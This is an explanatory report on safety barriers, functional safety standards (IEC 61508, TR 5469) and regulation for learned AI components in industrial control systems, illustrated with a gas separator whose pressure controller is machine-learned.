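# Performance, independence and verification of safety barriers in control systems that use AI

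## Safety barriers, control systems and learned components

A safety barrier is a measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits the harm it causes. Chemical plants, offshore platforms, railways, aircraft and nuclear power stations depend on barriers such as automatic shutdowns, relief valves, fire walls and operators who respond to alarms. Many of these barriers now run on software. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with how far people can rely on such systems to act when needed. Its central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998.

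The standard grew out of an earlier dispute about new technology. Until the 1980s, engineers built shutdown logic from electromechanical relays. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts that when programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to inspect than a relay circuit and easier to change, and a fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The industry responded with rules for specifying, writing and checking the code. These rules are based on the assumption that someone wrote the code to a specification. That assumption fails for a *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and this causes most of the difficulties with AI in hazardous plants.

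### A gas separator

One piece of equipment can carry nearly all the concepts. A separator is a pressure vessel that receives a mixture of gas and liquid from oil or gas wells. The liquid settles at the bottom and the gas leaves at the top. Lundteigen uses such a vessel as a teaching case: a control valve on the outlet closes when it should not, the inflow continues, and the pressure climbs towards a level the vessel cannot hold. Now change one thing in that case and let a learned component control the pressure. The plant then has this equipment:

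- A learned pressure controller reads the process measurements and moves the gas outlet valve to keep the pressure in its normal range.
- If the pressure passes a high limit, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has to work out what is wrong and act, for instance by cutting the inflow.
- At 80 bar an automatic trip closes the inlet valve. It has its own pressure transmitter, its own logic unit and its own shutdown valve.
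- At a still higher pressure a mechanical relief valve opens and lets gas out to the flare, where it burns.

The trip is a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and final elements (here a valve) that together perform an automatic safety function. The relief valve also performs a safety function, but the term does not cover it because it contains no electronics and opens by its own mechanism. The term does not cover the operator either.

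### Barriers, functions and elements

Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, reviewed the literature of several industries and found no common definition of "barrier". He proposed defining it as any means, physical or not, planned to prevent an accident or other unwanted event, keep it from spreading or reduce its effects. The word "planned" means that a measure counts only if reducing risk is at least one of its purposes.

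Sklet also distinguishes the *barrier function*, which is the job to be done, from the *barrier system* that performs it. He recommends naming the function with a verb and a noun, such as "close flow". A *barrier element* is a part of the system that cannot perform the function alone. The shutdown valve on the separator is an element because it would never receive the command to close without a transmitter and logic.

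*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), a report by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, distinguishes technical, organisational and operational barrier elements. Technical elements are equipment, organisational elements are people with defined roles and specific expertise, and operational elements are the actions those people must perform. A better alarm on the separator would improve only the technical element, because the barrier also needs an operator who understands the process and who cuts the inflow when the alarm sounds.

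Sklet narrows the concept by requiring a barrier function to have a direct and significant effect on the undesired event or its consequences. He calls anything with at most an indirect effect, such as the testing of gas detectors, a *risk influencing factor*. This distinction helps classify AI applications. A model that predicts which shutdown valves will need maintenance may do a lot for safety, but it does not intervene when the pressure rises, so by Sklet's test it influences a barrier and is not one itself.

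Barriers can be passive or active. A passive barrier, such as a fire wall, works simply by being in place. An active barrier has to detect a condition, decide on a response and carry it out, and it fails if any of those steps fails. A learned component could detect the condition, as in a camera system that recognises flames, or decide on the response.

### The bow-tie

Engineers often draw barriers in a bow-tie diagram. The hazardous event is the knot in the middle, lines from the causes run into it from the left, and lines to the possible consequences run out to the right. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Introduction*, call the barriers on the left proactive and those on the right reactive. For the separator, the diagram in words looks like this:

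| Causes | Barriers before the event | Hazardous event | Barriers after the event | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller closes the outlet valve; the valve jams; too much gas arrives from the wells | Operator who answers the alarm; automatic trip; relief valve | The vessel fails under pressure and releases gas | Gas detection and emergency shutdown; isolation of ignition sources; water deluge; escape routes | Fire, explosion, injury, death |

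Whether a barrier prevents an event or limits its damage depends on which event the analyst chooses as the central one. Sklet gives an example that fits the separator. A shutdown against overpressure prevents the event if the event is a gas release, but limits the damage if the event is the overpressure itself. Two analysts can therefore classify the same shutdown differently and both be right. For the separator, the central event is the gas release.

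The table lists the learned controller as a cause, not a barrier, although it will keep the pressure down for almost all of its time in service.

### Control functions and safety functions

A control function keeps the process running within its normal limits. A safety function brings the process to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. The process industry assigns these functions to separate systems because a control system can handle many disturbances, but not all. Some are too large or too sudden for it, and others, as *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) points out, originate in its own hardware or software. A trip that shared its logic with the failed controller would fail too. One of the central requirements on a safety instrumented system is therefore that a fault in another system must not keep it from working.

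Markussen and colleagues explain that because Norwegian offshore rules require this separation, the requirements for developing and checking control software are not particularly strict. The threshold for using AI in a control function may therefore be lower than for a safety function, where they did not expect to see AI in the near future. This arrangement works only if something outside the controller can detect that the process has become unsafe. The separator meets this condition because the trip has its own transmitter and only has to compare one reading with 80 bar. Other hazards cannot be detected by comparing a single reading with a limit. The AI cannot be relied on to signal the problem either, because an algorithm does not necessarily trigger an alarm when it meets a situation outside its training.

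Safety functions also differ in how often they have to act. A *demand* is a hazardous situation to which a function has to respond; routine tests and spurious activations do not count. IEC 61508 distinguishes three modes of operation. A low-demand function, such as a process shutdown or a car airbag, faces one demand a year or fewer on average. A high-demand function, such as the emergency stop on a machine, faces more. A continuous-mode function, such as railway signalling, keeps the system safe as part of normal operation.

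Continuous functions are the difficult ones because they are always in use, so a failure can cause harm before anyone finds it. Often the system also has no safe "off" state. An oil and gas plant can usually be made safe by shutting it down, but an aircraft in trouble has to keep flying until it reaches an airport, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running.

The pressure controller on the separator also runs continuously, but it remains a control function because the trip and the relief valve protect the separator if it fails. Without them, the same controller with the same software becomes a continuous safety function, and every requirement on it changes. Markussen and colleagues see the petroleum industry drifting toward such functions. They argue that more automation makes it harder to detect an unwanted condition independently, and that the industry ends up with complex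 functions that have to work all the time.

### Probability of failure on demand

The trip on the separator is idle almost all the time. If its valve seizes open, production continues as before, and the fault shows only when someone tests the valve or the pressure reaches 80 bar. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that a failure of the safety system may have no consequence until a demand occurs, so the plant must test regularly for failures that nothing else reveals. These periodic checks are called *proof tests*.

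The usual measure for a low-demand function is its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average probability that the function does not work when a demand occurs. It is an average because the chance of a hidden fault grows between proof tests. The *risk reduction factor* is one divided by the PFD. In Lundteigen's example, a function has a PFD of 0.005, so it fails on average once in 200 demands and has a risk reduction factor of 200. If a demand occurs once a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years.

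IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For low-demand functions the ranges are:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

High-demand and continuous functions have separate SIL ranges, measured in dangerous failures per hour. Process plants usually need only SIL 1 or SIL 2, and more rarely SIL 3, because they can spread the risk reduction over several barriers. Railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4 because few other systems could share the risk reduction.

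A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function, not to a device. A controller may be certified as suitable for SIL 3 functions, but a function that uses it can still fall short of SIL 3 if its valve is too weak to close against the flow.

Lundteigen explains that safety integrity levels are needed in addition to the PFD because the PFD calculation does not include every type of failure, and its data and models are uncertain. The level therefore also determines how much effort must go into the hardware architecture, software, tools and working procedures. A team that builds a SIL 3 function must follow stricter rules than a team that builds a SIL 1 function, whatever PFD they calculate. Learned components have at least as much trouble meeting these requirements as meeting the PFD target.

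### How engineers train and install a learned component

Two kinds of training matter most for control systems, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes both. In *supervised learning*, developers collect examples, each labelled with the correct answer, and an algorithm fits a mapping from inputs to answers. For example, training on pressure and flow records marked "normal" or "valve sticking" could produce a fault detector. In *reinforcement learning*, the algorithm tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually arrives at a control law, which is a rule that assigns an action to every state it can observe.

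The separator's controller would most naturally come from reinforcement learning. Nobody would allow trial and error on a live gas plant, so the developers would build a simulator of the vessel and write a reward that favours steady pressure. Over many simulated hours the algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until the reward stops improving. The developers then test the network on situations they held back from training, fix the parameters and install the result on the plant's control hardware. From then on it reads the sensors, computes a valve position, sends it, and repeats. (Some learned systems go on adjusting their parameters in service. In that case the plant is running a slightly different component every week.)

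In this sequence, nobody writes down what the controller should do in each situation. The simulator and the reward serve as the specification instead. Lundteigen similarly observes that AI systems in general are specified implicitly by their training data, which makes their specification vaguer than that of a conventional safety system.

### Random and systematic failures

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, explain that IEC 61508 divides failures by cause into random hardware faults and systematic faults, which include software faults. Which methods work depends on the type of fault.

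Random hardware failures come from physical processes in individual items, such as a spring corroding, a seal wearing or an electronic part giving out. Nobody can tell when a given valve will fail, but a thousand similar valves in similar service fail at a fairly stable rate. The textbook chapter *Systematic Failures, Especially Software* associates these failures with the constant part of the "bathtub curve", the period between early defects and final wear-out. A constant rate makes it possible to calculate PFD. It also makes redundancy worthwhile, because two valves seldom fail at about the same time.

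Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, design, code, installation or use. The mistake causes a failure every time the triggering conditions return. From the outside, a systematic failure can look identical to one caused by ageing hardware. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists a measurement that is too low as one failure mode of a pressure transmitter. An ageing circuit can cause that, and so can a technician who set the wrong measuring range. If the technician set the same wrong range on all three transmitters of a redundant group, the redundancy doesn't help, because all three will read low together in a *common-cause failure*.

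A learned component's errors are systematic. Once the developers have fixed the network's parameters, the same inputs always produce the same output. Suppose the simulator used for training never produced a long slug of liquid, which can travel up a pipeline and fill much of the separator at once. When such a slug arrives and compresses the gas, the controller has no training on anything similar and moves the outlet valve the wrong way. It will do the same for every later slug that produces the same readings.

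These failures are systematic, but they look random in the plant's records because the wells produce slugs at irregular times. The log shows a bad valve movement in March, two in June and one in November, and an engineer might well fit a failure rate to those dates. The controller responds to slugs consistently, so the fitted rate holds only for this year's pattern of slugs. If the operator opens a new well that produces slugs every week, the old rate becomes worthless even though nobody has changed the software.

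There is a fair objection. Markussen and colleagues note that some AI systems are not deterministic: run the same test twice and the results may differ. For those systems "the same input gives the same error" is too strong. Still, the chance of an error on a given input comes from the training and the design, not from wear, and it returns whenever that input returns. (The chip that runs the network can of course fail at random like any other chip. That failure belongs to the hardware.)

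Two common remedies are therefore much less effective. Installing a second copy of the controller protects against a dead chip but not against the slug, because both copies respond in the same wrong way. Replacing the unit does not help either, because the new one has the same parameters. Careful specification, design and checking do reduce systematic failures, but this is where Lundteigen finds AI hardest to fit into IEC 61508. She interprets the current edition, from 2010, as not permitting AI. Among the properties it requires of safety software, she highlights a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Training gives developers no direct way to demonstrate any of these.

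### Three questions for every barrier

Whatever a barrier consists of, its owner has to be able to answer three questions about it.

To perform adequately, the trip must have a low enough probability of failure on demand (PFD) and close the valve soon enough and tightly enough, since a function can be highly reliable and still act too late. For the learned controller, which is not a barrier, the related question is how often it will push the pressure up to the level where the barriers have to act.

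Multiplying the risk reductions of the alarm, the trip and the relief valve makes sense only if they are independent, meaning that the failure of one neither causes another to fail nor makes that failure more likely. On the separator, the alarm is the barrier most likely to lack independence. If it uses the same transmitter as the controller, one false low reading can make the controller respond wrongly and prevent the alarm from sounding.

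A proof test is a good way to check the trip's valve, because it shows whether the valve has seized since the last test, but it is a poor way to check a learned component. The controller's mistake with liquid slugs has been there since training. A test that steps the pressure up and checks that the outlet valve responds will pass every year without revealing that mistake, which will go unnoticed until a slug arrives.

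## Deciding the AI's role and the rules that follow

A machine-learned component's role in the plant largely determines how much an engineer has to prove about it. One network may suggest when to service a separator's shutdown valve, and another may decide when that valve closes. Even if they had the same architecture and supplier, almost no rules would apply to both. Engineers therefore have to classify the application before they set requirements, plan tests or choose barriers.

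### What the application does to the barriers

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three people who work on safety technology at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, sorts AI applications by their effect on safety barriers. An application can itself be a technical barrier element, as when it intervenes in a developing accident and shuts down equipment. It can instead affect how well a technical barrier works. The paper's example is an application that gathers data from across a facility, checks the condition of barrier equipment and looks for unforeseen combinations of deviations. An application can also affect how well people carry out a safety-critical task, for instance by working out the state of the plant when alarms flood the control room.

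They call the influences on equipment and on people *performance shaping factors*, a term close to Sklet's risk influencing factor. These influences can be good or bad. For example, a diagnosis tool may have been trained on years of normal operation but only a few incidents, and operators who rely on it may lose the skill to work without it.

The scheme is a response to two kinds of assessment that Ringstad and colleagues find unhelpful. One only tests a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions. The other uses frameworks so detailed that a plant can hardly comply with them while the technology keeps changing. Barrier analysis is specific to one installation, so the same diagnosis tool can be assessed differently on two platforms with different barriers. The paper contains no worked assessment and leaves the practical methods to later work.

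The scheme also leaves out the separator's learned controller. The three roles describe AI inside barrier management, but the controller is not a barrier, does not help maintain one and does not advise the operator. It belongs in the bow-tie as a cause because it can start the accident, and an analyst who asked only about the three roles would miss it.

### What kind of system it belongs to

Markussen and colleagues classify by the kind of system, and this does catch the controller. They distinguish five classes of programmable system whose errors could contribute to a major accident:

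| Class | Task | Example on the separator | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system | Detects a hazardous condition and brings the process to a safe state | The trip at 80 bar | Strict, including IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 |
| Control and monitoring system | Regulates the process | The learned pressure controller | Established, but less strict |
| Advisory system | Analyses data and recommends actions | A tool that suggests which well to cut back | Few |
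| Planning system | Plans operations and maintenance | A program that schedules work on the vessel | Few |
| Condition monitoring system | Detects faults and predicts failures | A model that watches the shutdown valve | Some, mostly on method |

They call all five "safety-related systems", which can cause confusion because IEC 61508 reserves that term for systems designated to perform safety functions. On the separator, only the trip meets that definition. The controller, the advisory tool and the maintenance planner are safety-related only in the wider sense.

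Fewer rules apply to the lower classes, but the hazard is not always smaller. Markussen and colleagues point out that people increasingly base decisions on software that analyses large amounts of data, so systems that once only advised have become more critical. They also distinguish time-critical systems from the rest. A wrong valve command takes effect at once, whereas a bad maintenance plan may not be carried out for a week, and somebody may notice the mistake before then.

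### Usage levels and technology classes

Neither scheme asks whether anyone knows how to show that the component is good enough. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469, adds that question. (The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has the same text.) It places an application on two axes. The *usage level* describes what the AI is for:

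| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example as a diagnostic |
| B1 | Only in the development of the system, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Only in the development of the system, where the resulting function cannot |
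| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

Level B is easy to overlook. A language model that drafts code for the trip never runs in the plant, but its mistakes can.

The *technology class* describes how far known methods can establish the properties that a safety function needs. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but developers can identify further requirements and checks to cover the rest. For class III, no known methods are sufficient.

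Different parts of a neural network can belong to different classes. The software libraries that carry out its arithmetic are class I because they are ordinary code, which reviewers can check in the usual way. The trained model is more likely to be class II or III. Much depends on whether anyone can write down what the model should do. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians on a road. The goal is clear, but it is hard to define every case in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. The separator's controller is easier to specify. It reads a few measurements, and an engineer can at least require that it never closes the outlet valve while the pressure is above a certain value. This makes class II plausible, although someone would still have to demonstrate that the network obeys the rule.

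The two axes together determine what the developers have to do:

- For class I technology they can apply the existing standards at every usage level.
- For class II they also need an additional set of requirements, which depends on the usage level.
- For class III at levels A to C, TR 5469 offers no route, because its authors knew of no properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough.
- At level D the class makes no difference, since safety does not depend on the AI.

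The same table requires all training at levels A to C to take place during development. A component that keeps adjusting its parameters in service is allowed only at level D.

TR 5469 presents this scheme as an example, not a fixed procedure, and gives no reliability figures for it. A system has to reach the same level of functional safety with or without AI.

### Four applications on the separator

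Applied to four possible uses of AI on the separator, the three schemes give these results:

| Application | Role (Ringstad and colleagues) | Class of system (Markussen and colleagues) | Usage level (TR 5469) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pressure controller | None of the three | Control and monitoring | C |
| Advisory tool that recommends what to do after a high-pressure alarm | Affects a safety-critical task | Advisory | C, sometimes A2 |
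| Monitor that estimates the condition of the shutdown valve | Affects a technical barrier | Condition monitoring | C or A2 |
| Learned logic that decides when to trip | Barrier element | Safety system | A1 |

The controller is at level C because it can affect how often the trip has to act. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The trip's separate transmitter, logic and valve do not justify level D, because they stop the controller from disabling the trip but not from driving the pressure up to 80 bar every week. Level C also assumes that the trip and the relief valve stay in place. Without them, the controller would move to A1.

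TR 5469 is stricter here than Markussen and colleagues, as it has no accepted route for a class III controller even at level C. They see a fairly low threshold for AI in control functions, because the barrier philosophy already assumes that such functions will sometimes fail. Their argument seems better for the separator, since the trip compares the pressure with 80 bar in the same way however opaque the network is. But it holds only if the barriers can cope with as many demands as the controller produces, so someone has to produce a defensible estimate of that number.

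The advisory tool stays at level C as long as the operator can respond to the alarm without it. Suppose the company instead builds the tool into the safety-related system, so that the operator sees its recommendation but not the underlying readings. The operator still makes the decision, so A2 is the natural level, but the safety function now depends on the tool.

The monitor's level can change if the plant starts to use it differently, even if the monitor itself stays the same. As long as it only prompts extra inspections, it is at level C, because if it misses a sticking valve, the next scheduled proof test should still find the fault. After two good years, the plant might use the monitor's record to justify testing the valve every three years instead of every year. Markussen and colleagues warn that such arguments can leave dangerous faults hidden for longer. The trip's reliability would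 then depend partly on the monitor, which would in effect be a diagnostic for the safety function. TR 5469 gives this as its example of level A2, and adds that the evaluation can depend on whether the diagnostic is critical or one of many minor contributions.

Learned trip logic belongs at A1 however the levels are interpreted. Markussen and colleagues see little reason to build it for petroleum plants, because the logic of their safety functions is too simple to justify the extra complexity. On the separator, a network would replace the comparison of a measurement with a single limit. But they can imagine AI activating a safety function that only a person can activate today. A camera that recognises a gas fire and starts the deluge might be an example. If people can still start the deluge and the plant's risk analysis does not rely on the camera, the camera can count as level C, which includes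 AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. Once the analysis relies on the camera, it is at A1 and has to meet the requirements for a safety function.

### Four strategies for software risk

Markussen and colleagues describe four ways the industry already manages software that may fail: independent safety functions, independent control functions, operational restrictions, and control functions built to high integrity. They argue that an AI error is often only a special case of software putting a process into an unwanted state. Which of the four measures a plant can use depends mainly on whether it can be shut down safely and whether anything can detect the problem independently.

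#### Independent safety functions

The separator uses this strategy, in which the safety function has higher authority than the control system and shuts the process down. The strategy requires a process that is safe to shut down, and it works best when a few measurements describe the whole safe operating range. The trip then acts on high pressure whatever the cause, and the owner can argue that AI in the controller does not undermine safety. The developers still have to train the controller to keep well away from the trip limit, or the plant will have needless shutdowns.

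When a few readings are not enough, a person has to realise that something is wrong and activate the safety function. Markussen and colleagues consider this variant much harder to defend. It typically requires a detailed risk analysis of the control function to identify which dangerous conditions the function could cause, how a person could notice each one without an alarm, and whether there would be time to act. All of this is harder with a learned controller whose behaviour is difficult to follow.

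#### Independent control functions

Some processes have no safe "off" state. Many drilling rigs use computer-controlled thrusters to hold their position (*dynamic positioning*), and would drift if the thrusters stopped. Ballasting systems, which keep a floating rig level by moving water between tanks, can't safely be switched off either. When a control function fails in these systems, another has to take over.

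The backup is a realistic option only if someone detects the failure and activates it in time. If people have to operate it by hand, they must be able to do so in all the conditions the rig works in, including bad weather.

The same strategy can protect against bad advice. If an advisory tool leads an operator into a mistake, the operator can use the ordinary control system to correct it, provided that system is technically independent of the tool. Without an alarm, though, the operator has to understand the process well enough to see that the advice was wrong.

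#### Operational restrictions

A company can also accept that the control function will sometimes fail, and limit the harm when it does, typically by keeping people out of the danger zone during an operation. Markussen and colleagues consider this highly relevant for AI and often the easiest way to reduce the risk to people. It suits a crane or a pipe-handling machine better than a separator, because a gas explosion reaches much further than a swinging load and an offshore platform has few places where people can keep that distance.

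#### Control functions built to high integrity

If none of these measures can reduce the risk enough, the control function itself has to be reliable enough. This is the usual approach for critical systems in aircraft, trains and cars, and corresponds to the continuous mode of IEC 61508. Markussen and colleagues call it by far the most demanding of the four.

One reason is that no outside barrier catches the worst error, so the risk reduction has to come from how the supplier develops the system. There is no agreed method for calculating the probability that software contains a serious fault or that operation will trigger one, and exhaustive testing is usually impossible. Safety standards instead prescribe very strict rules for specification, design, coding and checking. If a supplier follows them, assessors treat the probability of a dangerous software failure as negligible compared with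 that of random hardware failures. Markussen and colleagues admit that this simplification is open to criticism, but they know of no better approach.

A learned component weakens the case further, because the rules were designed for code that someone wrote to a specification. An assessor who treated a neural network's failure probability as negligible would be relying on experience with a different kind of software.

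Meeting the requirements is also expensive, because they extend to the operating system, the drivers and the communication protocols. Car and aircraft suppliers can spread the cost over many identical units, but the owner of a single separator cannot. Markussen and colleagues add that few people in Norway have experience with this kind of development, because hardly any Norwegian companies supply safety-critical controls for aircraft, cars or trains.

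Changing the controller can therefore require changes elsewhere in the plant. If AI makes a control function harder to supervise, the owner may have to switch a safety function from manual to automatic activation, which can require new types of sensors and more advanced logic.

### What binds companies on the Norwegian shelf

The regulations of Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, bind the companies. They mostly state the results that a company has to achieve, and leave the technical solution to the company. Markussen and colleagues pick out the provisions that matter most for software:

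- The failure of one component or system, or a single mistake, must not lead to unacceptable consequences.
- A system must enter or maintain a safe state if one of its subsystems fails.
- Barriers must be independent.
- The company must be able to detect problems with its barriers and know their status.

These rules apply to a learned controller as they do to any other. The regulations also require companies to qualify new technology before they use it.

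The regulations come with guidelines that recommend particular standards. The guidelines are not legally binding, but a company that follows a recommended standard can normally assume that it meets the regulation. A company that chooses another solution has to document that the solution is at least as good. Most companies prefer to avoid this burden of proof, which is much of the reason they follow IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 offshore.

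IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industry. It mainly covers the complete safety instrumented system, and the hardware and software inside that system are expected to meet the relevant parts of IEC 61508. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the software requirements of IEC 61508 by working to IEC 61511 instead.

Far fewer requirements apply outside safety functions. A supplier of an ordinary control system is quite free to choose its hardware, operating system and development method. By the end of 2024, Markussen and colleagues had found no standard or guideline written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry, and they urged companies to produce one together.

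Havtil has also published guidance on barriers, a memorandum whose central principle is that barriers supplement a safe and robust solution rather than replace it. The separator's owner therefore cannot use the trip to excuse a carelessly designed controller, or leave out the trip because the controller has performed well.

### IEC 61508 now and in its next edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and contains very little about AI. Part 3, which covers software, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for designing software architecture and grades it as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. That entry covers only one narrow use of AI, so it is not a general ban. Lundteigen concludes from the edition's general requirements for safety software that it does not permit AI. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with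 AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

An annex to TR 5469 assesses how well each technique in Part 3 of IEC 61508 suits AI. Many carry over, including probabilistic testing, interface testing and error-detecting codes. Coding standards and restricted programming languages work for the surrounding software but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal proof is possible for portions of the code but hardly possible for the whole application. Developers who say their learned component "follows IEC 61508" should therefore be able to say which parts of the component do.

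IEC's entry for Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC gives the same date for Part 3. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. The 2010 edition applies until then.

The changes for AI look modest. According to IEC, Part 1 clarifies how AI fits within its scope and otherwise mostly refers to outside guidance. Part 3 adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and for offline support tools. The tool requirements could matter for the AI development tools at level B.

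BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, a consultation page from the British standards body, shows how the clarification might work. Under this draft, the standard applies as it stands to class I technology, but applies to class II only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend this option to class III software, although companies could still use safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs it. A draft scope for Part 3, also from BSI, mentions classes II and III together, so the drafts were inconsistent on this point and the final wording may differ from both.

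TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, whereas a technical report only provides information. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is to contain the requirements, and Part 2 the guidance. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. National bodies can still ask for technical changes at the committee draft stage.

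If the final text of the new edition of IEC 61508 keeps the draft's approach, the developer of a class II safety function will need both that standard and TS 22440. The new edition could well appear before all of TS 22440 is ready, and in the meantime the recognised route for developers would be incomplete.

### European law

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its categories differ from those in the safety standards. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. Markussen and colleagues note that the second half of this definition covers more than what the petroleum industry calls a safety system.

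An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, for which listed EU legislation requires third-party assessment. Or it may belong to a listed area of use, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Because loss of supply can endanger the population, Markussen and colleagues conclude that the category includes both traditional safety systems and AI systems that can interrupt gas deliveries. On that reading, the separator's controller could be a high-risk system if its failure would stop gas exports, even though Norwegian safety rules place few requirements on it as long as the barriers are sound.

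The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. This leaves advisory, planning and monitoring tools in what Markussen and colleagues call a grey area. A company that puts an existing AI system to a new purpose that makes it high-risk has to meet all the requirements for that category. A company should check whether this applies in cases like the valve monitor, which began as a maintenance aid and was later used to justify longer test intervals.

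Compliance with the Act would not show that a plant is safe against major accidents. Ringstad and colleagues argue that the Act's concept of risk concerns threats to social and human values and differs from the one engineers use for critical systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

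The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 deals with learned safety components more directly. It requires an outside body to assess the conformity of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, so the manufacturer's own declaration is not enough. The phrase clearly covers a component that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a network whose parameters the developers fix before installation, which describes most of the learned components that TR 5469 would allow in a safety function.

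### Guidance on language models

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and allied agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The separator's controller and trip are operational technology, which is hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance creates no legal duties. It advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology settings.

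That advice rules out a language model as trip logic, but not one that summarises alarms for the operator. If the company uses a model for summaries, it should assess it as an advisory tool that affects a safety-critical task. A summary that leaves out the high-pressure alarm could delay the operator as much as a failed transmitter would.

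## Setting performance requirements for each barrier

Nobody can test the requirement "the trip shall protect the vessel against overpressure" because it doesn't specify at what pressure the trip must act, how fast and how tightly the valve must close, or how often the trip may fail. Sklet recommends describing a barrier's performance by five attributes: functionality, reliability, response time, robustness, and the triggering event or condition. Some barriers need fewer (a fire wall has no trigger), but the trip on the separator needs all five.

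Process plants record such requirements in a *safety requirements specification*. Lundteigen lists the contents that IEC 61511 prescribes, including the trip points, the response time, the leakage allowed through a closed valve, the assumed sources and rate of demands, and the highest acceptable rate of needless trips. The specification must stay up to date for as long as the system is in service.

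The table compares the trip with a learned component that might one day perform a safety function: a camera that recognises gas fires and starts the deluge. The values for the trip are illustrative.

| Attribute | Trip at 80 bar | Learned fire camera |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Closes the inlet valve with leakage below a stated rate | Recognises a gas flame above a stated size, in stated light and weather |
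| Reliability | PFD of at most 0.005 | Misses at most a stated share of fires, for a stated mix of fires |
| Response time | Valve closed within 15 seconds of the pressure passing 80 bar | Full water flow within a stated time of ignition |
| Robustness | Still closes if a fire heats the valve and its cables | Still works in the heat and smoke of the fire it has to detect |
| Trigger | Pressure of 80 bar in the vessel | A real fire, whether or not the network recognises it |

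### What changes when the barrier is learned

*Functionality* is a barrier's ability to perform its specified function under given technical, environmental and operational conditions. Sklet distinguishes it from reliability with the example of a shutdown valve that closes on every command but leaks internally, so it is reliable but performs only part of its function. The number, type and location of gas detectors determine their functionality, while their reliability is the probability that they give a signal once gas reaches them.

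Reliability and functionality are harder to separate for a learned component. If the camera misses a flame in fog, the cause could be an unreliable network or a specification that omitted fog. The developers therefore need to define an *operational design domain*, which describes the inputs and conditions that the component has to handle. A miss inside the domain counts against reliability, while conditions outside it are a gap in functionality that another barrier has to cover.

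*Reliability* for the trip means its PFD, which depends on how its parts age and how often someone tests them. For a trained network with fixed parameters, it depends on the inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the network's probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. wrong(x) is 1 if the network gives the wrong answer to x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. Until someone retrains the network, only P(x) can change. Suppose the camera misses one fire in a thousand by day and one in ten at night. Its PFD is about 0.05 if half of all fires start at night, but about 0.01 if only a tenth do. A PFD for a learned component is therefore incomplete without the mix of demands it applies to.

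*Response time* runs from the deviation that should have activated the barrier until the barrier has performed its function. The end point is full closure for a shutdown valve and delivery of the specified amount of water for a deluge, even if the fire is still burning. Response time includes the time before the deviation is detected, so it also includes any time a network takes to collect images before it produces a result.

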